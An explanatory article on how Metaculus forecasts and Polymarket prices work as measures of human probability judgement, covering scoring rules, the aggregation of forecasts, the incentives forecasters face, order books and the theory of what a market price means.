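# Metaculus forecasts and Polymarket prices as measures of human probability judgement

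## What are Metaculus and Polymarket, and how can a probability be judged?

Metaculus and Polymarket are two websites that publish probabilities for future events, such as an election result, an interest-rate cut or the outbreak of a war. On Metaculus, people state how likely they think an event is, and the site combines their answers into one number. On Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and readers take the contract's price as the probability of the event.

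The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, which has taken forecasts since 2015. It is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose (Metaculus, 2022). Anyone can sign up, set a slider to a probability, and change or withdraw that forecast until the question closes. Forecasters stake no money, but they can earn places on yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals, and cash prizes in tournaments (Metaculus, *Less Noise, More Truth*). The Metaculus Cup that runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 has a modest pool of $5,000, and Metaculus will add $2,500 if the Community Prediction (the site's combined forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Around the end of 2025 Metaculus counted about 3.0 million predictions on 21,138 questions, 9,201 of them resolved.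 *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, reports that 1,130 people entered the Spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 of them answered more than three quarters of the questions.

Shayne Coplan founded Polymarket in New York in June 2020 and still runs it. Its users trade with one another rather than with a bookmaker. One dollar creates a pair of shares, one Yes and one No. The winning share later pays a dollar and the losing share pays nothing. Someone who buys a Yes share for 65 cents gains 35 cents if the event happens and loses 65 cents if it does not, and Polymarket tells its users to read that price as a chance of about 65%. One French trader won about $85 million on Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 presidential election. In 2022, after a regulator fined it for running an unregistered exchange, the company shut out customers in the United States. It readmitted them in December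 2025 through a separate American exchange. Quartz (2026) reported that this exchange dropped its waiting list in mid-May 2026.

Polymarket has grown very fast since. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) put the combined monthly trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi at $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July. Polymarket accounted for about $12.9 billion of the July total, including $10.6 billion from sports. *Trump Jr’s fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round* (Dina, 2026) reported a funding round that valued Polymarket at $21 billion. *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a figure of about $14.77 billion for October on the American exchange alone, but that measure counts every contract at its full payout, so a thousand shares bought at 10 cents each count as $1,000 even though the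 buyer spent $100.

Most of this money is also traded outside Metaculus's main subjects, which are science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), found that over 80% of Polymarket's volume was in sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. His old job gives him a reason to favour Metaculus, but the July figures for sports are consistent with his finding.

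### Questions that end as Yes or No

The simplest kind of question to forecast on either site is a binary question, which is about a future event and ends as Yes or No under written rules. One example from Metaculus is "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?", which ended as No because the rate fell below 5% before then. The official decision on how a question ended is called its resolution.

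Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question on the site. Besides Yes or No, they can resolve it as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that proved false. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

Polymarket leaves the decision to its users and to UMA, an outside system for settling contracts. Polymarket says that once the outcome is known, anyone may propose a result by putting down a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or premature. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it stands. A dispute requires an equal bond and leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's token vote on the result. The whole process takes four to six days when there is a dispute. Short-term contracts on whether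 an asset's price goes up or down settle automatically from a price feed instead.

These procedures matter because a forecast on either site predicts a ruling. Suppose there is a 60% chance that two governments announce a truce by June, but only three in four such announcements would satisfy the written rules, which require a signed text. The right probability for the question is then 45%. Metaculus also doesn't score annulled questions, so if a question has a 40% chance of Yes, a 40% chance of No and a 20% chance of annulment, a forecaster who wants a good score should enter 50%.

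### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% is almost impossible to refute, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen 30% of the time. The solution is to look at many forecasts together. The most familiar test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

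If a forecaster correctly gives ten independent questions a 70% chance each, exactly seven will resolve Yes only 27% of the time. With a hundred such questions, the number of Yes resolutions will fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time. That range is still too wide to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 70% from one who should have said 65%, so claims about calibration need large samples. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) described a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched event rates, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

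Two other measures score each forecast individually. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
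|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log penalty is infinite.

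Metaculus bases its points on the log score. In one of its worked examples, an 80% forecast held for all five days of a question that resolves Yes earns 100 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 68 points, which is about 14 a day. On this scale, a 50% forecast always earns zero.

Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they truly believe. For example, if a forecaster believes 70% and reports r, the expected Brier score is 0.7(1−r)² + 0.3r², which simplifies to (r−0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when r is 0.7, and reporting 0.9 instead raises it from 0.21 to 0.25. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4r, so the best report would be 100%.

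Polymarket has no scoring rule, since profit rewards accurate forecasts instead. A trader who thinks an event has a 75% chance of happening and buys Yes shares at 65 cents expects to gain 10 cents on each one. The trader never has to state the 75% estimate, and nobody else learns it.

The 0.21 left over in that formula equals 0.7 × 0.3. In general, for a Yes/No event with probability p, p(1−p) measures event uncertainty, or how hard the outcome is to predict. It is also the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows p. The value of p(1−p) is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 50%.

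A forecaster can be well calibrated and still give very little information. If the home side wins fifty of a hundred football matches, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who gives it an 80% chance in fifty of the matches, of which it wins forty, and a 20% chance in the other fifty, of which it wins ten. Only the second forecaster helps anyone tell the matches apart, and the second has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25.

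If the hundred matches were even, though, nobody could have done better than to forecast 50%, and the score of 0.25 would be due to the difficulty of the matches. A raw score always depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. A calibrated forecaster who only ever said 88% or 12% would get about the same score. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the crowd was skilled or the questions were easy, and Asterisk gives this as a reason why scores are hard to compare across platforms.

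### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the probability

Everyone knows that a fair coin has a 50% probability of heads, and the event uncertainty of the next toss is 0.25, the highest possible value. If someone secretly bends a coin, so that every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally plausible, the right forecast for the next toss is also 50% and event uncertainty is also 0.25. But for the bent coin the probability itself is in doubt, which is best called uncertainty about the probability.

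The difference between the coins appears when they are tossed more than once. The chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 33% for the bent one, because a bent coin that lands heads once probably leans that way. After eight heads in ten tosses, the forecast for the fair coin stays at 50%, while the forecast for the bent coin rises to 75%. An election or a war happens only once, so the difference that remains is how far the forecast ought to move when evidence arrives.

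The usual way to represent this second kind of doubt is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the curve. Its height at a probability x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). For the bent coin, the curve starts flat, as Beta(1,1), and each head adds one to α and each tail adds one to β. Beta(3,2) therefore represents what we know after two heads and one tail, and Beta(30,20) what we know after 29 heads and 19 tails. Both have a mean of 0.6.

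| | Beta(3,2) | Beta(30,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, and forecast for the next toss | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Middle 95% of the curve | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.46 to 0.73 |
| Chance that the true probability is below 0.5 | 31% | 8% |
| Forecast after five more tails | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A person holding either curve, Beta(3,2) or Beta(30,20), would enter 60% on Metaculus and have the same reason to buy at 55 cents on Polymarket. After five tails, however, the two curves would give very different probabilities. Before those tosses, event uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under both curves. Under Beta(3,2), 0.04 of this comes from not knowing the coin's bias and would disappear if the bias were known. Under Beta(30,20), that part is only about 0.005, and the rest comes from the randomness of the toss.

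Neither platform collects α and β from forecasters or traders. Each gives a headline number and a spread of numbers around it, which can look like a Beta curve but mislead about the uncertainty that a Beta curve describes. On Metaculus, the spread is a histogram of the share of forecasters who gave each probability at one moment, so it shows how much people disagree. On Polymarket, it is a histogram of the share of recorded prices at each level over some window of time, so it shows how much one price moved, perhaps because of news or a single large order. If a hundred people have all seen the same two heads and a tail, they may all answer 60%, and their histogram will be a spike even though each of them should have a wide Beta curve. A price can also move from 40 to 80 cents in a week, which gives a wide histogram, while traders feel quite sure of the odds at every moment. The problem is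 to work out what each headline number and each spread measures, and when, if ever, the spreads can represent uncertainty about the probability.

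## What does a Metaculus forecast measure?

The main number shown on a Metaculus question is the median of people's current forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more. How well it represents what those people believe depends on how Metaculus combines their forecasts and which forecasts it rewards.

### From the slider to the headline number

The forecast slider stops at 0.1% and 99.9%, so someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to enter one in a thousand, and the headline number can't go lower either. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes how people can see the crowd's median and quartiles on the same page once Metaculus has revealed them. Later forecasts are therefore not independent of earlier ones.

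A person's forecast counts until they change or withdraw it. They can also reaffirm it, which records the same probability with a new date. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, or about 36 days for a question open for a year. Forecasters get a reminder email first, and they can change the percentage in their settings.

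Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction from the standing forecasts, leaving out bots by default. It numbers the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest and gives the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, the probability with half of the total weight on either side.

These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. In a crowd of 100, the newest forecast has about 8,100 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest 13 have just over half of all the weight. If all 100 people have said 30% and news then leads them to switch to 80% one at a time, the headline number stays at 30% through the twelfth update and jumps to 80% at the thirteenth. In a crowd of 900, the change would take about 40 updates. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that, on a question with N forecasters, about √N people have to update to move the number substantially.

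The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts. If a question gets no new forecasts for a month, the latest one keeps its full weight, even if much has happened in that time.

Metaculus illustrates the process with a five-day question with three forecasters. The last row below applies the published weights to the same forecasts, assuming that Bailey answered after Alex.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
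|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Cedar | | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Community Prediction in Metaculus's example | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted median with e^√n | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

On the first day the combined forecast is 70%, halfway between 80% and 60%. When Cedar joins, Bailey's 60% becomes the middle forecast. When Bailey withdraws, only 80% and 20% are left, so the combined forecast falls to 50%. The withdrawal doesn't change the combined forecast for earlier days.

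The example uses plain medians, presumably for simplicity. Under the published formula, the newer of two forecasts has about 60% of the weight, so it alone determines the weighted median. With only a handful of forecasters, the headline forecast may be little more than the most recent forecaster's opinion.

### What the median ignores

A median depends on which side of the middle each forecast is on, but not on how far away it is. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* gives the example of a crowd at about 90% and a newcomer who thinks that is much too high and enters 5%. The newcomer's forecast may well be bad, but it points in the right direction if the crowd is overconfident. It has the same effect on the median as an 85% forecast would, provided nobody else's forecast lies between 85% and 90%. This protects the headline forecast from unreasonable forecasts and entry mistakes,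 but it also discards the strength of a well-founded objection.

The median also doesn't account for how sure people are or how much they know. A person who has seen three tosses of a bent coin and a person who has seen 48 may both enter 60%, and the median counts them equally. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* was confident that Tether, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, would not collapse in 2021, and complained that Metaculus had no way to bet heavily on this view. On Polymarket, someone that confident can buy more shares.

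Metaculus used to publish a second number, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better track records. It also extremised the combined probability, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Extremising makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, tests how much skill matters on 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The employee ranked forecasters by their record before each question opened and recalculated the Community Prediction using only the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30. The best five did worse than all the other forecasters combined, and even the best thirty never clearly beat the full crowd.

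The Metaculus Prediction, which took forecasters' track records into account and which Metaculus deprecated in November 2024, was slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction in most comparisons. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127 for all questions, averaged over their whole lifetimes. Ignoring track records therefore makes the Community Prediction only slightly less accurate on average, though the loss can be larger on the occasional question where one forecaster knows the answer.

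### Why honest forecasts score best

Metaculus can only combine the forecasts people enter, so it matters whether they enter what they believe. It encourages them to do so mainly through the Baseline score, the log-based scale on which a 50% forecast always earns zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates the expected scores of different forecasts for a person who believes an event has an 80% chance.

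| Forecast entered | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if the event happens | +48 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Points if it doesn't | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average, given the 80% belief | +24 | +28 | +21 | −34 |

A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance but enters 90% scores 17 points more than they would have with 80% if the event happens, and 100 points less if it doesn't, so they lose about 6 points on average. Entering any probability other than the one they believe also lowers their expected score. If someone believes q and enters r, their expected log score is q·ln(r) + (1−q)·ln(1−r). Its slope is q/r − (1−q)/(1−r), which is positive when r is below q, zero when r equals q, and negative when r is above q.

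Small departures from a forecaster's true belief lower the expected score only slightly, though. A person who believes 80% and enters 75% loses about one point out of 28. The penalty for exaggeration is large, but forecasters have little incentive to work out whether they believe 75% or 80%.

The Peer score compares forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score (using natural logarithms) and the log scores of everyone else on the question, so the Peer scores on any question sum to zero. If the five-day question above resolves Yes, Alex scores +96, Bailey +10 and Cedar −106.

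Metaculus averages both scores over the whole life of the question. A forecaster might skip the first day of a five-day question that resolves Yes, then forecast 40% for one day, 70% for two days and 80% on the last. Their daily Baseline scores would be 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. This averaging rewards people for forecasting early and for updating when the news changes.

Averaging creates a problem for questions that can end early. Suppose that a worker has a performance review this week, with a 20% chance of being fired on the spot. If they survive it, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast for "fired this year" is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before the question ended, this week's forecast would count for the entire score if the worker were fired this week, and for a fifty-second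 of it otherwise. A forecaster could therefore expect a better score from entering 99% this week than from entering 24%.

Metaculus prevents this with score truncation. When a question ends early, the remaining days up to the scheduled close count as zeros in the average, so each day has the same weight whatever happens. For the worker's question, the April 2024 edition of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives expected scores of +36 for the honest strategy and +68 for the 99% trick without truncation, compared with +56 and +48 with truncation. As a result of truncation, someone who correctly forecasts an event that happens in the first week gets almost no points for it, which puzzles many new users.

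### Copying and prizes

A proper score gives people a reason to report what they believe, but they may simply believe the crowd's forecast. On the second day of the Alex, Bailey and Cedar question, a fourth person who knew nothing about the subject could enter the average of the three forecasts, 53%, and earn about 15 Peer points whether the answer was Yes or No. This works because the Peer score compares a forecast with the geometric mean of the others, which is never higher than their average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved a similar result for relative Brier scores.

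Sempere and Lawsen wrote about an older points system, which Metaculus stopped using as its main score in late 2023. Under that system, forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two, then a top-50 forecaster, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. They also argued that copying makes the headline forecast slower to change, because people lazy enough to copy rarely come back to update.

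Metaculus's main defence against copying is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens. While it is hidden, early forecasts can't anchor later ones, so a forecast from this period is better evidence of independent judgement than one from the day after. Tournament questions often have a longer hidden period, and Metaculus can make the forecasts standing during it count for half or even all of a person's coverage, the share of the question's lifetime for which they had a forecast in place. "Spot" scores count only the forecast standing at a particular moment, usually when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction.

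Tournament prizes distort forecasts in a different way. Since March 2024, each person's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Squaring encourages people to forecast on every question, but it also rewards gambling. A forecaster who is certain to end with 100 points has a squared score of 10,000. One who has an even chance of ending with 0 or 200 has the same average score, but an average squared score of 20,000. With many independent questions, luck tends to cancel out, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" in that case. Forecasters have more incentive to exaggerate their probabilities in a short tournament, or in one where most questions depend on the same election.

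### Forecasters who want their points soon

A proper score can fail to reward honest forecasts if people care when they receive it. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, start with a best-of-three match between Alice and Bob in which Alice has won the first game. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series in game two and a 25% chance of winning it in game three, so the honest forecast is 75%. Bob can only win in game three. A forecaster who receives a score as soon as the series ends, and who values points after game two 10% more than points after game three, should give Alice's early win 10% more weight. This raises the best forecast to 0.80/1.05, or 76%. If the forecaster values early points 50% more, it rises to 80%.

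The same logic applies to any event that could happen at any time before a deadline. The question can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline, so an impatient forecaster enters too high a probability. If the question is instead whether the current situation will last, it can resolve early only as No, and the forecast should come out too low. Score truncation doesn't remove this incentive, because it fixes how many points an early Yes earns but not when the forecaster receives them.

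Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect in 2,005 binary questions they obtained from Metaculus in August 2024 and sorted by hand. In 775, the answer would come on a scheduled date, as in "Will Republicans control the US Senate after the 2022 election?". Another 798 were about events that could happen at any time, such as "Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024?". Of the rest, 197 could resolve early only as No, and 235 were ambiguous. They kept only questions whose deadlines had passed, since events that happen surprisingly early would otherwise be overrepresented. Then they compared calibration on the first two groups for 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind.

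These forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated on scheduled events. When they entered 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time if it was scheduled, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any moment.

The two groups of questions differ in other ways. For example, elections made up 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of the others. Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the forecasts so that both groups had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each forecaster only with themselves, in case different people chose different kinds of questions. The gap between the groups hardly changed, and it did not depend much on how many forecasts a person had made. According to their fitted model, people give about 33% to a scheduled event whose real frequency is 30%, and about 36% to an equally likely event that could happen at any time. At a real frequency of 70%, the two forecasts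 are 70% and 79%. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that calibrating the second group as well as the first would improve its Brier score by more than 3.5%.

The gap seems well established, but its cause is less clear. People may overestimate how often dramatic things happen. An earlier analysis, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found that Metaculus users overestimate the chance of Yes, and more so for distant events, which would fit either explanation. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on the limited set of questions that could resolve early only as No, and they doubt that a cognitive bias would change direction in this way. But a bias towards expecting change would, because someone who overestimates the chance that a government falls will also underestimate the chance that it survives.

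The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that impatience explains all of it. At a forecast of 25%, the odds of Yes were about 0.30 for scheduled events and 0.21 for the others. For impatience alone to explain the difference, forecasters would have to value points from an early Yes about one and a half times as much as the same points at the deadline. That would be remarkable impatience, since half of the forecasts looked less than 118 days ahead and most earned only reputation. Hoga and Lehmann, however, suspect that their data understate the incentive, because most people dislike misreporting and many don't know the scoring rules in detail.

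Readers should adjust forecasts on "Will X happen before this date?" questions downward, at least when the event could come at any moment and would break with the status quo. The figure of 17% for a stated 25% comes from individual forecasts, though, and the Community Prediction may be off by a different amount. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask about a state of affairs on a fixed date, such as "Will China have invaded Taiwan on the 1st of January?", and reward forecasters only then.

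### Stale, rounded and copied forecasts

When a Metaculus forecast differs from what the forecaster believes, the cause is probably lack of effort in most cases. People forecast honestly once, then forget to update the number when their view changes. In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, Metaculus gave this as the reason for its reaffirm button. Automatic withdrawal goes further by removing old forecasts. Headline forecasts from before automatic withdrawal may therefore include more outdated forecasts than current ones do, which matters when comparing old Metaculus data with new.

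The e^√n weights handle stale forecasts well on busy questions but poorly on quiet ones. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes a different weighted median, which estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed and gives the most weight to forecasts made since then. Old forecasts would then lose weight after a burst of news but keep it through a quiet month.

People also round, so Metaculus forecasts cluster on multiples of five far more than beliefs plausibly do. The scoring rule gives them little reason to stop, since somebody who believes 82.5% and enters 80% loses about 0.3 Baseline points on average. Rounding is more harmful near the ends of the scale, where going from 1% to 5% multiplies the stated risk by five. It also tends to make the headline forecast stick at round numbers and then jump, so a move from 65% to 70% may come from one or two people moving the median from one cluster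 of answers to the next.

The evidence on herding is mixed. Forecasters enter the current median more often than chance would suggest, even on questions where the median isn't a multiple of five. But if later forecasters mostly copied the median, the spread of forecasts should shrink as the crowd grows. On binary questions that resolved within a year, it barely did. The middle half of the forecasts covered about 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32. The median also moved by an average of 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd.

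These figures date from the old points system, when the reward for copying was greater, so they are fairly good evidence that copying doesn't dominate the Community Prediction. But they would look much the same if a constant fifth of forecasters had copied the median from the start. Some people also enter the median because they have thought about the question and agree with it, and their forecasts look exactly like copied ones.

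## What does a Polymarket price measure?

Metaculus asks people for probabilities, while Polymarket collects only their orders to buy and sell. How well a Polymarket price measures people's probability judgements therefore depends on how those orders set the price, and on what we can infer about a person's beliefs from their willingness to pay 37 cents for a share.

### From orders to the displayed price

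Every contract has an order book, which lists the prices at which people offer to buy shares (bids) and to sell them (asks). A trader can either add an order to the book and wait, as a maker, or accept the best price already there, as a taker.

A new contract has no price until two orders match. If one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, Polymarket uses their combined dollar to create one share of each. After that, traders can also buy and sell existing shares. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) also describes the reverse. When a Yes holder and a No holder both want to sell at compatible prices, the exchange destroys the pair of shares and divides the dollar behind it between them.

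A Yes share and a No share are together always worth a dollar, which ties their prices together. If Yes cost 55 cents and No cost 40, anyone could pay 95 cents for a certain dollar, and people would keep doing so until the discount disappeared. A bid of 34 cents for Yes is therefore the same as an offer to sell No at 66 cents.

The probability Polymarket shows is normally the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask. In Polymarket's example, the highest bid for a Yes share is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40 cents, so the site shows 37%. A person who wants to trade immediately pays 40 cents to buy a share or receives 34 cents for selling one. The displayed probability may not match the price of any order.

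If the gap between the best bid and the best ask exceeds $0.10, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead of the midpoint. Suppose the best bid is 34 cents, the best ask is 40 cents, and the last trade was at 40 cents. The site displays 37%. If the person bidding 34 cents cancels and the next-best bid is 28 cents, the midpoint falls to 34 cents. But the gap is now 12 cents, so the displayed probability rises to 40%, even though the only change is that a buyer left.

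### What researchers can download

According to Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, each point in a contract's price history has a time, a price, and the width in seconds of the window in which Polymarket observed that price. A width of 3,600 means an hourly point, and zero means an exact tick. The guide doesn't specify whether an hourly price is an average, a midpoint at one moment, or the last trade. Its sample values include 0.255, which is probably a midpoint, because orders near that price are normally in whole cents.

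Polymarket keeps one-minute price points for at least 7 days, five-minute points for at least 60 days and thirty-minute points for at least 90 days. Only three-hour and twelve-hour points are permanent, so someone studying a contract from 2024 gets at most eight prices a day from this source. The spacing can also vary within one download, so a researcher calculating a time-averaged price has to weight each point by the time it covers.

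If nobody has traded a contract and its order book is empty, a request for the last trade price returns 0.5. A researcher could mistake this placeholder for a human forecast of 50%.

The other source is the trades themselves, which are recorded permanently on a public blockchain. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to April 2026. These records also need cleaning. A $100 order that meets two waiting orders leaves two records, and a purchase of No at 40 cents has to be converted to a Yes price of 60 cents. Qin and Yang also removed the roughly 53% of records that came from Polymarket's own routing addresses.

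Bids and asks never reach the blockchain, so anyone who wants a detailed record of them has to capture it live. For *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) recorded 30 billion updates from Polymarket's public feed over 52 days in early 2026.

### Does the price equal what traders believe?

Most researchers treat the price as the market's probability. Fan and colleagues do so by assuming that traders are risk-neutral (they care only about their average profit) and that a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) reads Kalshi prices the same way but warns about fees, attitudes to risk and differences in belief.

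The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that the price need not equal traders' average belief, even if they are all risk-neutral. Suppose every trader has the same budget, say $100, and a fixed belief about the event. A risk-neutral trader who thinks Yes is underpriced spends all $100 on it, whether they think it is slightly or greatly underpriced. Everyone else spends $100 on No.

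Let the price of Yes be π, and let f be the fraction of traders who think the probability is above π. Each of them buys 100/π Yes shares, and each of the others buys 100/(1−π) No shares. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so f/π must equal (1−f)/(1−π), which means f equals π. At a price of 30 cents, 30% of traders therefore think the probability is above 30%, and we can't infer anything more about their beliefs from the price.

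The mean belief can therefore vary widely. It is lowest if the optimists are barely above π and the pessimists are all at zero, which gives π × π, or π². It is highest if the optimists are all at 100% and the pessimists are barely below π, which gives π + (1−π)π, or 2π − π². A price of 50 cents is compatible with any mean belief from 25% to 75%, and a price of 10 cents with any from 1% to 19%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, that people don't bet everything they have on a small disagreement. They gave traders logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

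y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

Under the Kelly rule, a trader who believes the probability of Yes is q when a Yes share costs p spends the fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of their money on Yes shares. If the fraction is negative, the trader buys No. Someone with $1,000 who believes 75% when the price is 65 cents buys about 440 Yes shares for $286, whereas the trader in Manski's model would spend the whole $1,000.

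Purchases are now proportional to the gap between a trader's belief q and the price π. The number of Yes shares must still equal the number of No shares, so the sum of y(q − π) over all traders, where y is a trader's wealth, must be zero. The price is therefore the mean belief weighted by wealth. If one trader with $9,000 believes 80% and nine traders with $1,000 each believe 40%, the price is 60 cents, although the simple mean is 44%. The price equals the simple mean only if wealth and belief are uncorrelated.

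In *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017), He and Treich proved that, if all traders share one utility function, the price is guaranteed to equal their mean belief only when that function is logarithmic. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz had tried other utility functions and other spreads of belief, and found that the price usually stayed close to the mean.

How much this matters depends on how much traders disagree. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecasts on a question typically covers about 22 percentage points. If Polymarket traders' beliefs varied about as much and were spread evenly from 8% to 52%, their mean belief would be 30%. The price would be 36 cents under Manski's assumptions and 30 cents under logarithmic utility. So the price probably differs from the mean belief by a few points, much less than the 25 points that Manski's limits allow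 at a price of 50 cents.

Under Manski's assumptions, the price also moves too little in response to news. If traders' beliefs run evenly from 40% to 60%, the price is 50 cents under either set of assumptions. If news then lowers everyone's belief by 40 points, the mean belief falls to 10%, but Manski's price falls only to about 17 cents. No shares become more expensive as No becomes more likely, so pessimists' fixed budgets buy fewer of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, proved more generally that prices react too little to news when there is a limit on how much each trader can invest.

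Manski, like Wolfers and Zitzewitz, assumed that traders don't learn from the price. A real trader who thinks an event has a 25% chance and sees a price of 50 cents may well wonder what the buyers know. If such traders revise their beliefs towards the price, the mean belief moves towards it too, but the beliefs are no longer independent judgements.

A price can differ from the mean belief and still be a good forecast, and the average record is reassuring. Qin and Yang found that shares trading between 40 and 50 cents paid out an average of 0.26 cents more than they cost. Manski's argument matters most to people who want to know what humans think rather than how often the event happens.

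### The bid-ask gap and fees

The table below compares the bid-ask spread, the trading fee and the average gain or loss per share. Dubach measured the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, on the 100 contracts with the most trading and 500 others chosen at random. He gives it as a percentage of the midpoint. The figures in cents are approximate because they are converted using the middle of each price band. The fee is what Polymarket now charges for immediate trades on elections and sports. The last column is Qin and Yang's average difference between what a share paid and what it cost.

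| Price of the share | Median bid-ask gap, Dubach | Fee per share, Polymarket | Average payout minus price, Qin and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.24 cents | −0.23 cents |
| 10–20 cents | 2.0 | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| 20–30 cents | 1.9 | 0.94 | −0.32 |
| 30–40 cents | 9.0 | 1.14 | −0.05 |
| 40–50 cents | 1.8 | 1.24 | +0.26 |
| 50–60 cents | 2.2 | 1.24 | +0.15 |
| 60–70 cents | 2.9 | 1.14 | +0.47 |
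| 70–80 cents | 3.2 | 0.94 | +0.76 |
| 80–90 cents | 1.9 | 0.64 | +0.98 |
| 90–100 cents | 0.5 | 0.24 | +0.56 |

Dubach emphasises that the gap, as a share of the price, is widest for unlikely events, at about 18% for prices below 10 cents compared with 4% around 50 cents. That is the right comparison for a buyer's percentage return. In probability terms, the gap is smaller for unlikely events, at about one percentage point instead of two, though one point still matters a great deal when the probability is only 5%.

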